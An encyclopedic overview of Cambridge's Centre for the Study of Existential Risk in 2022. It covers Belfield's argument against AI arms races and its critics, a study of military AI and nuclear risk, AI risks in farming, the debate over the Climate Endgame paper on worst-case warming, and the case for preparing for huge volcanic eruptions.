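# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2022

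## The centre at ten years and its work on AI governance

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its staff study threats that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, including pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Its three founders are the philosopher Huw Price, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, and the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who was Astronomer Royal in 2022.

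An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large worldwide loss that need not end humanity. *AI governance* covers the laws, standards, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. The circles around the centre include *effective altruism*, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It has been a major source of money for research on existential risk. Many of its members hold some form of *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On that view, extinction is worse than almost any other disaster because it would end humanity's whole future.

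### Founding and tenth anniversary

Accounts differ on when the centre began. CSER (2021) celebrated ten years in December 2021, counting from a conversation about global catastrophic risk that Price and Tallinn had in a Copenhagen taxi. Matthijs Maas, a CSER researcher, dated the formal founding to 2012 in a talk he wrote up in April 2022. He added that the first researcher started only in late 2015, which probably explains why CSER (2022) gave 2015 as the year of establishment in a job advertisement.

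CSER turned ten in 2022, but it had already celebrated with an internal panel. No public anniversary event appears in its news lists for June and July 2022 or among the highlights of its activity reports for January to March and April to August.

According to CSER, Tallinn told the panel that the founders had three different centres in mind. One would have strong links to the British government, another would increase the topic's impact in the world, and the third would do "hardcore" academic research. He also said the obstacles in 2011 were a lack of funding, talent and reputation. Academics needed all three before they would risk their careers on the subject.

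In the first week that Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist, worked at the centre as one of its earliest postdocs, *Wired* carried articles about "supermen saving the world" and a top-ten list of risks. She worried that people would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or a vanity project. By 2021 she found the field much more serious, and Tallinn thought its reputation had greatly improved, though both were insiders judging their own work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director, cited five papers in Nature group journals within a few months and one paper with more than 500 citations.

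The panel did not settle how the centre should divide its time between academic work and working with officials. University careers reward writing and teaching, and time spent with officials reduces the time for both. The panellists expected some researchers to specialise in one or the other, and cited engineering as a model because people who build machines are as respected there as people who publish. Rees also called for more work on unlikely but very severe climate outcomes, and colleagues of his published on the subject the following summer.

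### The centre in 2022

Maas put the staff at 28 in April 2022 and grouped their work into four clusters: AI, biological risk, environmental collapse, and the methods and ethics of studying existential risk. The AI team worked on AI safety, forecasting how AI might affect the world, and governance.

That month the centre held a three-day conference on catastrophic risk at Jesus College, Cambridge. According to the programme (CSER, 2022), the first day dealt with future risks, the second with real catastrophes such as Fukushima, AIDS and Covid, and the third with policy. In the AI session, Tina Park of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, spoke about bringing affected communities into AI development. Shahar Avin of CSER talked about exploring extreme risks through role-play, and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger discussed the existential risk from ever larger systems. Jess Whittlestone,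 also on the panel, illustrated the career question raised at the anniversary, having left a senior post in the Cambridge AI team to run AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

On 1 July CSER (2022) announced a search for a director, with five years of funding, to lead a team of 25 researchers. The new post would replace that of executive director. The director's duties included securing the centre's long-term place within the university, so that place was still not assured after ten years. Applications closed on 16 October.

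### The arms-race argument

The AI work that won a prize that year, *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), began as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In the piece, also billed as "Cautionary Lessons from the Manhattan Project and the 'Missile Gap'", CSER researcher Haydn Belfield looked back at two groups of American experts who thought they were racing a totalitarian enemy.

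Belfield writes about the "sprint", a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. Experts come to believe that a hostile power is sprinting towards a decisive weapon, so they urge their own government to do the same and then work on the programme themselves. Belfield thinks governments would not have started these programmes without the experts' advocacy and could not have finished them without their labour. If the rival was never sprinting, there is nothing to deter, and the programme only brings the weapon into the world sooner and gives the rival a reason to build one too.

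Leo Szilard kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for six years because he saw that it could lead to an atomic bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme, because they feared a German one. The American programme received serious funding in October 1941. Eight months later Hitler decided against a rapid programme to build a bomb. His advisers thought it would take three or four years, too late to matter, and the war economy was short of materials and labour. The Americans continued their programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from it after learning, in late 1944, that there was no German programme to deter.

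Belfield guesses that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, assuming that no government would have paid for such a project in peacetime. Its effect on the Soviet Union is clearer. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949, only four years after the war, because their spies had stolen information from the project.

The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In June 1961 US intelligence revised its estimate to four Soviet missiles, all at one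 site, when the United States had about forty.

By then the American build-up was under way, and it continued. In October 1961 the United States made clear in a public speech that it had seen through the Soviet bluff. Nine days later the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. Belfield speculates that the episode contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Two shorter cases show similar mistakes. In the mid-1950s the United States built more than 2,500 bombers to counter a Soviet fleet whose size it had wildly overestimated. In the 1970s Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and ran the largest such programme in history even though the United States had shut its own down.

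He draws a parallel with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He fears that researchers who worry about AI will one day decide that an opponent, most likely China, has a better than 10% chance of building AGI first, and will then back a sprint costing some $84 billion a year. He advises them to check first whether the opponent is really racing, by watching whether top researchers stop publishing, where the big computing clusters are and what they run, and what governments spend. He also distrusts secrecy. American officials classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, so people without the clearance went on believing in the missile gap. He wants scientists to remember that they can refuse to take part in a race.

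### Objections, and the Bulletin article

Readers on the forum quickly found weaknesses in the argument. One of them, Stefan, noted that both main cases support the thesis, while contrary cases get only a passing mention. In one contrary case, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that he had not shown a general pattern. He had wanted people to remember the story so that someone would stop to check before the next sprint.

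Christian Ruhl's objection is the strongest, because it holds even if every historical fact in the essay is right. In the 1940s nobody could know what Hitler had decided. What mattered was how bad each possible mistake would be. One can write his point as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is sprinting, *L* the harm if the rival wins unopposed, and *C* the harm from a needless sprint. If sprinting would prevent *L*, it is worth doing when

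*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been twenty times worse than getting nuclear weapons early, any chance of that monopoly above about 5% justified the Manhattan Project. The scientists of 1941 had good reason to think the chance was higher than that.

Belfield conceded that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew, but maintained that *p* is not fixed. Better intelligence in 1942 or 1957 could have lowered it at little cost. He also pointed out that the build-ups continued after the truth became known in 1944 and 1961. *C* is therefore larger than it first appears, because whoever starts a sprint is unlikely to be able to stop it. The calculation is even less clear for AI, because *C* then includes the chance that the sprinter loses control of its own system, which would harm everyone.

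Specialists in nuclear strategy raise a different objection, questioning whether countries arm because their rivals do. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites work from the 1970s by Albert Wohlstetter, who found that the United States did not instigate the arms race with the Soviet Union, and by Colin Gray, who traced arms competitions to many causes particular to each country. A commentary in War on the Rocks likewise refers analysts to Cold War studies that tested this "action-reaction" model. If the Soviet Union was going to arm for its own reasons, American restraint would have achieved less than Belfield supposes. The objection weakens his account of the bomb less than his account of the missiles, because the stolen designs directly link one programme to the other.

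Belfield and Ruhl then wrote an article together, which Ruhl (2022) said in his forum announcement grew out of his critical comment. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 14 July. It uses the same history to make a more careful claim. Belfield and Ruhl borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, for a build-up that fits a state's real security situation badly, and they grant that some sprints are justified. They also expect more such mistakes with AI, because software is harder to verify than missiles and, as the AI expert Missy Cummings has argued, a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so lure others into chasing abilities that nobody has. They saw American worry about an "AI gap" in 2022 in the same way, since the United States and its allies led in chips,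 influential research and talent.

This article won the Bulletin's 2022 Leonard M. Rieser Award, as Belfield and Ruhl (2022) reported on the CSER site that December. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, particularly praised the line that not all sprints are mistaken, the point Ruhl had pressed in his comment.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) asked whether the military use of AI could itself cause a global catastrophe. They circulated their study, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, in 2022, and it came out in a book a year later. They reviewed the existing literature against a fixed threshold of at least one million deaths, in several regions of the world, within anything from minutes to several years.

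Maas and colleagues began with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, and especially swarms of small armed drones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had estimated that such a drone might cost $100. If half of them hit and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost only $40 million. Maas and colleagues do not dispute that a swarm could do to a city what the Hiroshima bomb did, but they doubt that swarms would kill a million people. At Aguirre's hit rate, that would take two million drones, whereas a 2019 industry forecast put purchases by the world's armed forces at about 2,000 attack drones over a decade. States that want to kill on that scale also already have other weapons.

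The argument about production has held up poorly. Russia and Ukraine have since used small attack drones in numbers far beyond that forecast, and the paper itself noted that civilian factories, which sold around five million drones in 2020, could make such an attack feasible. The claim that nuclear powers have little need of swarms for mass killing still holds.

Maas and colleagues worried more about the combination of AI with nuclear weapons, which can already cause a catastrophe. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. They describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. The most obvious is letting software decide on a launch or choose the targets. Few states seem to want that, though the Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system, "Perimeter", to fire its arsenal if an attack cut off the Kremlin.

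The other routes do not require AI to control nuclear launches. AI may speed up a conflict until leaders have no time to check a false alarm. It may fail in a system that the nuclear forces depend on, such as the power grid. Forgeries may corrupt the information that leaders rely on in a crisis. AI-assisted hackers may break into the command network, or into a conventional system that shares its equipment, and the victim may mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike. Last, AI elsewhere in the armed forces may upset the balance that keeps each side from striking first. Belfield's theme returns here, because an adversary may act rashly in response to an AI system that does not exist if it believes that the system does.

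The authors rank these dangers but assign them no probabilities. Garcia (2025) later agreed with their top entry, naming the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk in the field. Garcia wrote *AI in military decision-making* for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that reports on catastrophic risks.

### AI in farming

In February 2022 Asaf Tzachor, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two agricultural researchers published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on the risks of AI's spread through farming. The paper is a reasoned survey, without an experiment or model, that covers a farming system's data, then its design, then its use at scale. AIhub's *Considering the risks of using AI to help grow our food* (2022) carried the university's announcement, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh urged designers to deal with the risks early.

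Research has focused for decades on wheat, rice and maize, leaving few records on crops such as cassava and sorghum, which the poorest farmers grow. Software trained on those records may give these farmers bad advice. A system designed only to raise yields may also repeat the harm of earlier farm technology, which increased harvests but polluted water and wore out soil. Smallholders, who work about 475 million of the world's 570 million farms, may miss the benefits altogether or become tied to proprietary systems they do not understand.

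The risk could become catastrophic at scale. If large areas grow a single variety of a single crop, and the same few programs control its water and fertiliser, one faulty model or sensor can ruin harvests across the whole area. An attacker who compromised those programs could do the same. In 2021, ransomware hit the meat company JBS and an American cooperative that supplies feed for 11 million animals. The paper proposes data cooperatives owned by farmers, design teams that include ecologists and anthropologists, and trials in "digital sandboxes", supervised farms where a new machine can fail without much harm. It does not estimate how likely a large failure is, but it shows how ordinary tools for making farming more efficient could cause one.

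### Influence, and the race argument since 2022

CSER's influence on AI policy is hard to establish. Maas lists contributions to the European Commission's proposed AI regulation, to the US standards agency NIST, to UNESCO and to the Council of Europe. He also notes that the British government's National AI Strategy mentioned the risk from AGI that does not share human aims, and that researchers on existential risk were meeting ministers. But he says that it is difficult to attribute any of this to a particular intervention, and that other groups deserve much of the credit. His list is evidence of access to policymakers, but it does not show that any official changed a text because of something CSER wrote in 2022.

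The race essay's reception is easier to trace, though mostly within effective altruism. A movement newsletter, *Monthly Overload of EA—June 2022* (2022), listed it among the month's top links, and later posts on the same theme cite it, including a widely read post from December 2022 on slowing down AI.

In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* criticises the Department of Energy for later calling for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. Belfield had warned of very nearly this kind of advocacy, including the comparison to the Manhattan Project.

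Its advocates were right about China, according to The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025). But the lessons it describes China applying are investment in talent and steady funding for research. That is serious competition, and it is hard to reconcile with the comfortable American lead that Belfield and Ruhl described in 2022, but it is still some way from a sprint in Belfield's sense. He also did not foresee who would do the spending. American technology companies now put more than his figure of $84 billion into AI data centres every year, and they are racing one another as much as they are racing China.

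Perhaps for that reason, critics of the race now rely less on the claim that it is imaginary. An article in AI Frontiers argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost everything, would endanger the United States even if the opponent were real, much as the nuclear arms race did. A commentary in Lawfare instead criticises the race metaphor, on the grounds that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often helps the others advance too. Google, for example, published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The Soviet Union also used its rival's plans for its 1949 bomb, though it had to steal them.

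## The Climate Endgame paper and the dispute over worst cases

The work on severe climate outcomes that Rees had asked for at the anniversary appeared on 1 August 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Luke Kemp of CSER was the lead author. His ten co-authors included Johan Rockström, Will Steffen and Timothy Lenton, all prominent in Earth system science. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected the question of whether climate change could cause societies to collapse worldwide, or even end the human species. They propose a research programme but do not try to answer the question themselves.

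### The argument

Kemp and colleagues begin by pointing out that most research on the effects of climate change deals with 1.5 or 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, although they put the world on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100. An earlier text-mining study, which Kemp co-wrote, found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, cover warming of at least 3 °C less than its likelihood would justify. Kemp and colleagues partly blame the Paris Agreement, which made 1.5 and 2 °C the standard reference points, and a professional culture in which scientists fear looking alarmist. Knock-on effects are also harder to study than direct ones.

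Extreme warming is possible even with lower emissions, because warming also depends on *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very high values are more probable than very low ones. Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C, in which case the same rise in CO2 would eventually cause more than one and a half times the warming implied by the best estimate.

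The 18% chance of warming above 4.5 °C is doubtful. John Halstead, who reviewed climate risk for longtermists the same year, pointed out that it does not follow from the IPCC's ranges. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves at most 34% outside the range. If that is split evenly between the two sides, warming above 4 °C has at most a 17% chance, and warming above 4.5 °C has less. A skewed distribution could make the 18% correct, but more than half of the remaining probability would have to lie above 4.5 °C. Warming that high is possible, but probably less likely than the paper suggests.

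Feedbacks add to the uncertainty. Thawing permafrost and a drying Amazon could release carbon that many models leave out. In one simulation, very high CO2 breaks up the low clouds that shade the oceans, which adds about 8 °C of warming. Kemp and colleagues call such effects largely speculative and see that as a reason to study them first.

"Climate Endgame" also argues that managing a risk well requires knowing the extremes, especially where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. One rule for such cases is minimax, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike the inequality behind Christian Ruhl's objection to Belfield, which weighs each mistake by its probability, minimax ignores probability. It can therefore be used where nobody can estimate the odds, but it gives a very remote disaster as much weight as a likely one.

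Knowledge of the extremes would also help with particular choices, such as whether governments should one day spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. This might improve the typical outcome but make the worst one worse, because the heat would return abruptly if the spraying stopped. Kemp and colleagues also suggest a "tail risk treaty", under which countries would make stronger commitments once warning signs of abrupt change appeared.

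"Climate Endgame" proposes a research agenda with four parts: the extreme states the Earth system could reach in the long run, how warming could cause mass death and illness, the fragility of societies, and "integrated catastrophe assessments" that combine these with other global dangers. It also calls for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports had covered the subject, and the one on 1.5 °C had prompted a great deal of new research.

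### Thresholds and reasons for concern

The term in CSER's own name plays little part in the paper. Kemp and colleagues find the usual definition of existential risk too ambiguous for scientific work, because it depends on what people value in humanity's long-term future. They prefer numbers:

- *Extreme climate change* is warming of 3 °C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100.
- *Global decimation risk* is the probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population within years or decades, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.
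- *Global catastrophic risk* is the same with a loss of 25%.

With almost 8 billion people alive in 2022, the 10% and 25% thresholds equal roughly 800 million and 2 billion deaths. Maas and his co-authors had set theirs at one million deaths for military AI, so the same phrase covers very different disasters even within one research centre. Kemp and colleagues admit that their percentages are partly arbitrary, but they chose 10% to mark a loss with some precedent and 25% to mark one without precedent.

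"Climate Endgame" gives four reasons for concern. First, changes in climate contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to all five great mass extinctions. The paper concedes that ancient collapses are an uncertain guide, since modern trade can bring food to places where the harvest has failed. Second, warming could directly set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. Third, it could strain many systems at once until they fail together, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Fourth, it could leave humanity unable to recover from a separate blow such as a nuclear war, or coincide with a natural shock such as a huge volcanic eruption.

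Much of this depends on the idea of a *risk cascade*, a chain in which one harm sets off the next. Suppose a cyclone destroys a region's electricity network and a heatwave follows. Without fans or air conditioning, many people die who would have survived the heat with the power on. A study that estimates storm deaths and heat deaths separately will miss these deaths. Kemp and colleagues want researchers to trace longer chains too, for instance by adapting the complex models economists built to understand the financial crisis.

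### Two billion people and the maize harvest

Today about 30 million people live in places with a mean annual temperature above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In "Climate Endgame", Kemp and colleagues calculate that about 2 billion will live in such places by around 2070. They combined temperatures from nine climate models with a projection of where people will live. The result is a count of people exposed to extreme heat and does not include an estimate of how many would die or move away.

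It also depends on an *emissions scenario*, an internally consistent description of how the world might develop, which modellers convert into quantities of greenhouse gases for their climate models. Scenarios are not forecasts. The one used here is SSP3-7.0. "SSP" stands for shared socioeconomic pathway, the 3 identifies a storyline about population and the economy, and the 7.0 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere traps by 2100. The scenario sets both the temperatures and the population, so lower emissions would shrink the hot area and slower population growth would put fewer people in it. Kemp and colleagues describe SSP3-7.0 as "middle-of-the-road" in one passage and as medium-high in another, and the second description is much more accurate.

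"Climate Endgame" takes its maize figure from an earlier study. At 2 °C of warming, the top four maize-producing regions have a 7% chance each year of losing more than 10% of their production. At 4 °C the chance is 86%. These estimates are tied to temperatures, so they do not depend on an emissions scenario in the same way. If emissions turn out lower than expected, 4 °C becomes less likely, but the projected losses at that temperature stay the same.

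### Are worst cases neglected?

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) made the fullest criticism in an October letter to the same journal, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that scientists neglect them. The two highest-emission scenarios, RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the last two IPCC reports on impacts. Pielke (2022), in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, added that about twenty studies a day were using these scenarios that year.

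Burgess and colleagues also argued that these scenarios are implausible, including SSP3-7.0, the source of the 2 billion figure. SSP3-7.0 describes a world that still depends heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. They proposed SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end case, with warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100. Economists project that this much warming would cause damage worth about 2% to 15% of world output. Even in a pessimistic economic storyline, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100. Burgess and colleagues still expected severe local damage, and thought that unlikely global catastrophes deserved some study.

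They also argued that predictions of doom can do harm. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, with up to 100 million coerced abortions. Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021 and worsened an economic crisis. In an international survey, 45% of young people said that thoughts of climate change affected their daily lives. The overpopulation case is a serious warning, because governments acted on a forecast that proved wrong. The other two examples are weaker, because the Sri Lankan ban had little to do with climate forecasts and the survey does not show whether research on extreme outcomes caused the distress.

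Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios does not show how much researchers have studied catastrophe. A scenario such as SSP5-8.5 specifies only what people emit, so a researcher can run it through a crop model without asking what happens when harvests, banks and governments fail together. They accepted that such high emissions look unlikely, but said that the world could still reach the same temperatures if the Earth system responds more strongly than expected, or reach them later if emissions continue for longer. They saw climate policy as insurance, which people buy against the worst outcome even when they expect a milder one.

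The reply is convincing on cascades. Kemp and colleagues had cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Their complaint that scientists neglect high temperatures is weaker. Halstead noted that almost every chart in the IPCC's impacts report shows results for about 4.4 °C. Researchers had studied very high levels of warming extensively, but mostly one sector at a time.

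The reply also contains a small calculation that Pielke attacked. Kemp and colleagues list five layers where things can go wrong: emissions, the Earth system's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, and the layers are independent, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%.

Pielke called this a simple mathematical error and multiplied the five risks instead, which gives 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Both calculations are correct, but the first assumes that failure in any one layer is enough for a catastrophe, and the second that all five must fail. If a catastrophe took failures in any two layers, the same 1% would give about one in a thousand. The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested, including how many failures it would take and whether 1% is close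 to right. Kemp and colleagues themselves say that the layers are not independent.

Pielke also challenged two pieces of evidence in the original paper. He objected that the upper figure of 3.9 °C came from a study with emissions data only up to 2015, although newer work pointed to 2.9 °C. He also disputed the claim that research on nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow a nuclear war, had helped disarmament in the 1980s. He quoted the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration used nuclear winter to justify its arms build-up. Badash's finding is some evidence against the hope that a frightening result will push governments the way scientists want.

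### The other letters

Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, supported the call for research but thought it was less new than it seemed. Disaster researchers had been writing about rare, extreme events since the 1970s, and the paper cited very little from the twentieth century. He also thought the paper used the idea of "tipping points" uncritically, since some ecologists doubt that such thresholds show up in the data. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kelman*, acknowledged the older literature but said little of it considers human extinction. They defended tipping points as a well-supported idea.

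J. B. Ruhl (not the Ruhl who wrote with Belfield) and R. K. Craig doubted that the IPCC was the right body for the work and proposed an independent government science agency modelled on the US Geological Survey. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed that the IPCC is slow and tends towards the lowest common denominator, but thought that an agency tied to one government would lack international legitimacy. They firmly rejected the idea of planning responses such as forced relocation without democratic consent.

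Bhowmik and two co-authors feared that talk of catastrophe would make people fatalistic, and called for a "Climate Long Game" built on public participation. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, saw no conflict between this programme and their own. They pointed out that studies comparing fearful with hopeful messages have given mixed results. They also noted that in one of the papers Bhowmik and co-authors cited, worry is the best single predictor of support for climate action. This correlation does not show that frightening people makes them act.

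### Halstead's review for longtermists

Halstead wrote his review as background research for a book on longtermism, and outside experts commented on it. He expected about 2.7 °C of warming on current policies, with a 5% chance of 4 °C and a well under 1% chance of 6 °C. He built several models of the risk that warming directly causes human extinction, and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 from any of them. His best guess for the risk from indirect routes, mainly war between great powers, was about 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to get an estimate above 1 in 1,000.

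Halstead compared these figures with forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which implied a 0.7% chance that synthetic biology would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100. That is 700 times his best guess for the indirect risk from climate change. He was asking where one more person or dollar would do the most good, and did not want the world to spend less on climate. He argued that climate already received about $10 billion a year from philanthropists, while other catastrophic risks received very little.

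Halstead and Kemp differ on what counts as the disaster. Halstead estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, while Kemp's main threshold is the death of a quarter of humanity, which civilisation might survive. A low probability of existential catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that Kemp's threshold is unlikely to be reached. They also differ on whether to put numbers on indirect effects. Halstead thinks a rough model at least helps people see where they disagree, while Kemp and his co-authors think the uncertainty is too deep to assign probabilities. Halstead conceded that many of the links in his war model had almost no research behind them, which is close to Kemp's complaint. Some readers also thought that a book-length review should have covered cascades in more detail.

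Kemp and colleagues disagree with Halstead on a factual question, whether CO2 could rise high enough to trigger the cloud feedback. They wrote that it could approach the necessary level by the end of the century. Halstead put that level at about 1,200 parts per million, compared with 415 in 2022, and could hardly construct a plausible path to it.

A forum post, *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, objected that longtermists set the problem aside too readily. It noted that the Future Fund, a large new funder of work on existential risk, did not list climate change among its interests.

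### What has happened since 2022

The critics have largely won the argument over emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) sets out the scenarios for the next round of international climate modelling. It calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have not followed that path. The new highest-emissions scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible". The paper describes plausibility as a subjective judgement and attaches no probabilities to any scenario.

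*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that the new scenarios give between 1.6 and 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C in the previous set. The scenario closest to current policies reaches 2.9 °C in 2100. Kemp's calculation of 2 billion people assumed 2.8 °C by about 2070, which this scenario would reach only around 2090. The total may therefore still reach 2 billion, but probably later and with a different population.

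The new scenarios support the critics only in part. The highest, at 3.3 °C, still counts as extreme climate change by Kemp's definition and is near the upper end of the range that Burgess and colleagues gave for their own high-end case. The scenarios' warming figures are also central estimates, and IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of modelling groups that produce such scenarios, warns that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 if the climate proves sensitive. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at one in four on the current-policy path. People in 2100 are also 10% to 25% poorer in the updated storylines than in the old ones, which weakens the argument from future wealth but does not overturn it.

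The modellers have also changed their methods in ways that Kemp and his co-authors would welcome. In most of the new runs, the models will calculate how much CO2 stays in the air, so the results will include more of the uncertainty about carbon feedbacks. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask modelling groups to continue every scenario to at least 2150, and some to 2500. But the scenarios leave out any damage from climate change to the societies producing the emissions, so cascades still have to be studied separately.

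The retirement of the top scenario quickly became political. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, quote President Trump's claim that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. In fact, researchers outside the IPCC design these scenarios, and the IPCC only uses them. The scientific dispute also continues. In September, Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, accused Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of using the new scenarios to revive discussion of RCP8.5. Two months later, Wei, Long and Zhou (2026) published a commentary whose title, *Climate scenarios revised, climate risks remain*, sums up the opposing view.

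The IPCC did not take up the proposal for a special report. Its member governments came closest in Istanbul in January 2024, when they discussed a report on tipping points, the topic that Kemp and colleagues had hoped to broaden. Bose (2024), in *IPCC's 7th assessment cycle to deliver product on adaptation*, records support from Brazil, Argentina, Switzerland and Japan. Belgium opposed it, Britain did not want to single the topic out, and the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and China wanted no additional special reports. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) shows that the governments agreed a work plan with only one special report, on cities. They asked for the other reports to cover the rejected topics where possible. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives 2028 or 2029 as the expected date of the next assessment.

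## The case for preparing for huge volcanic eruptions

On 15 January 2022 an undersea volcano in Tonga, Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai, erupted for eleven hours. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the plume rose 58 kilometres, tsunamis reached nearly 20 metres and the blast split an uninhabited island in two. Instruments had never recorded a larger explosion in the atmosphere, yet only four people died. In *Are We Ready for the Next Massive Volcano?* (2022), published in Nautilus, the volcanologist Michael Cassidy described the confusion that followed. The nearest seismometer was about 700 kilometres away, in Fiji. The eruption had cut the undersea cables, so nobody abroad knew whether hundreds or thousands had died, and ash on the runway stopped a relief plane from landing for four days.

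Cassidy, of the University of Birmingham, wrote *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022) with Lara Mani, who studies volcanic risk at CSER. *Nature* published the three-page commentary on 18 August. In "Climate Endgame", published less than three weeks earlier, Kemp and his co-authors had mentioned a huge eruption as a shock that might hit a world already weakened by warming. Cassidy and Mani wanted governments to prepare for one in its own right, because they put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six. Mani told Eos that philosophers, not volcanologists, had written the existing work on worst-case eruptions.

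### Magnitude and cooling

Volcanologists measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass of material it throws out, and each step up the scale means ten times more. The Icelandic eruption that grounded European flights in 2010 was a 4, Krakatau in 1883 was a 6, and Indonesia's Tambora in 1815 was a 7. Eruptions of magnitude 8 and above are often called super-eruptions. Cassidy told Leffer in *Humanity Is 'Woefully Unprepared' for a Major Volcanic Eruption* that Tambora's output would cover the United Kingdom in 40 centimetres of ash. He put Hunga Tonga at magnitude 5 or 6.

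The cooling comes mainly from sulphur gas, which turns into fine sulphate particles if the plume carries it into the stratosphere. These particles spread around the world and reflect sunlight for up to about five years. Tambora killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about one degree, according to the University of Cambridge. Crops failed, and famine, riots and epidemics followed.

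A bigger eruption does not always cool the planet more. In an Effective Altruism Forum post published before the commentary, Cassidy and Mani compared Toba, a magnitude 9 eruption about 74,000 years ago, with the magnitude 7 eruption of Rinjani in 1257. Toba threw out more than a hundred times as much material, but the two probably released similar amounts of sulphur. Hunga Tonga did little to cool the climate, partly because seawater removed much of its sulphur.

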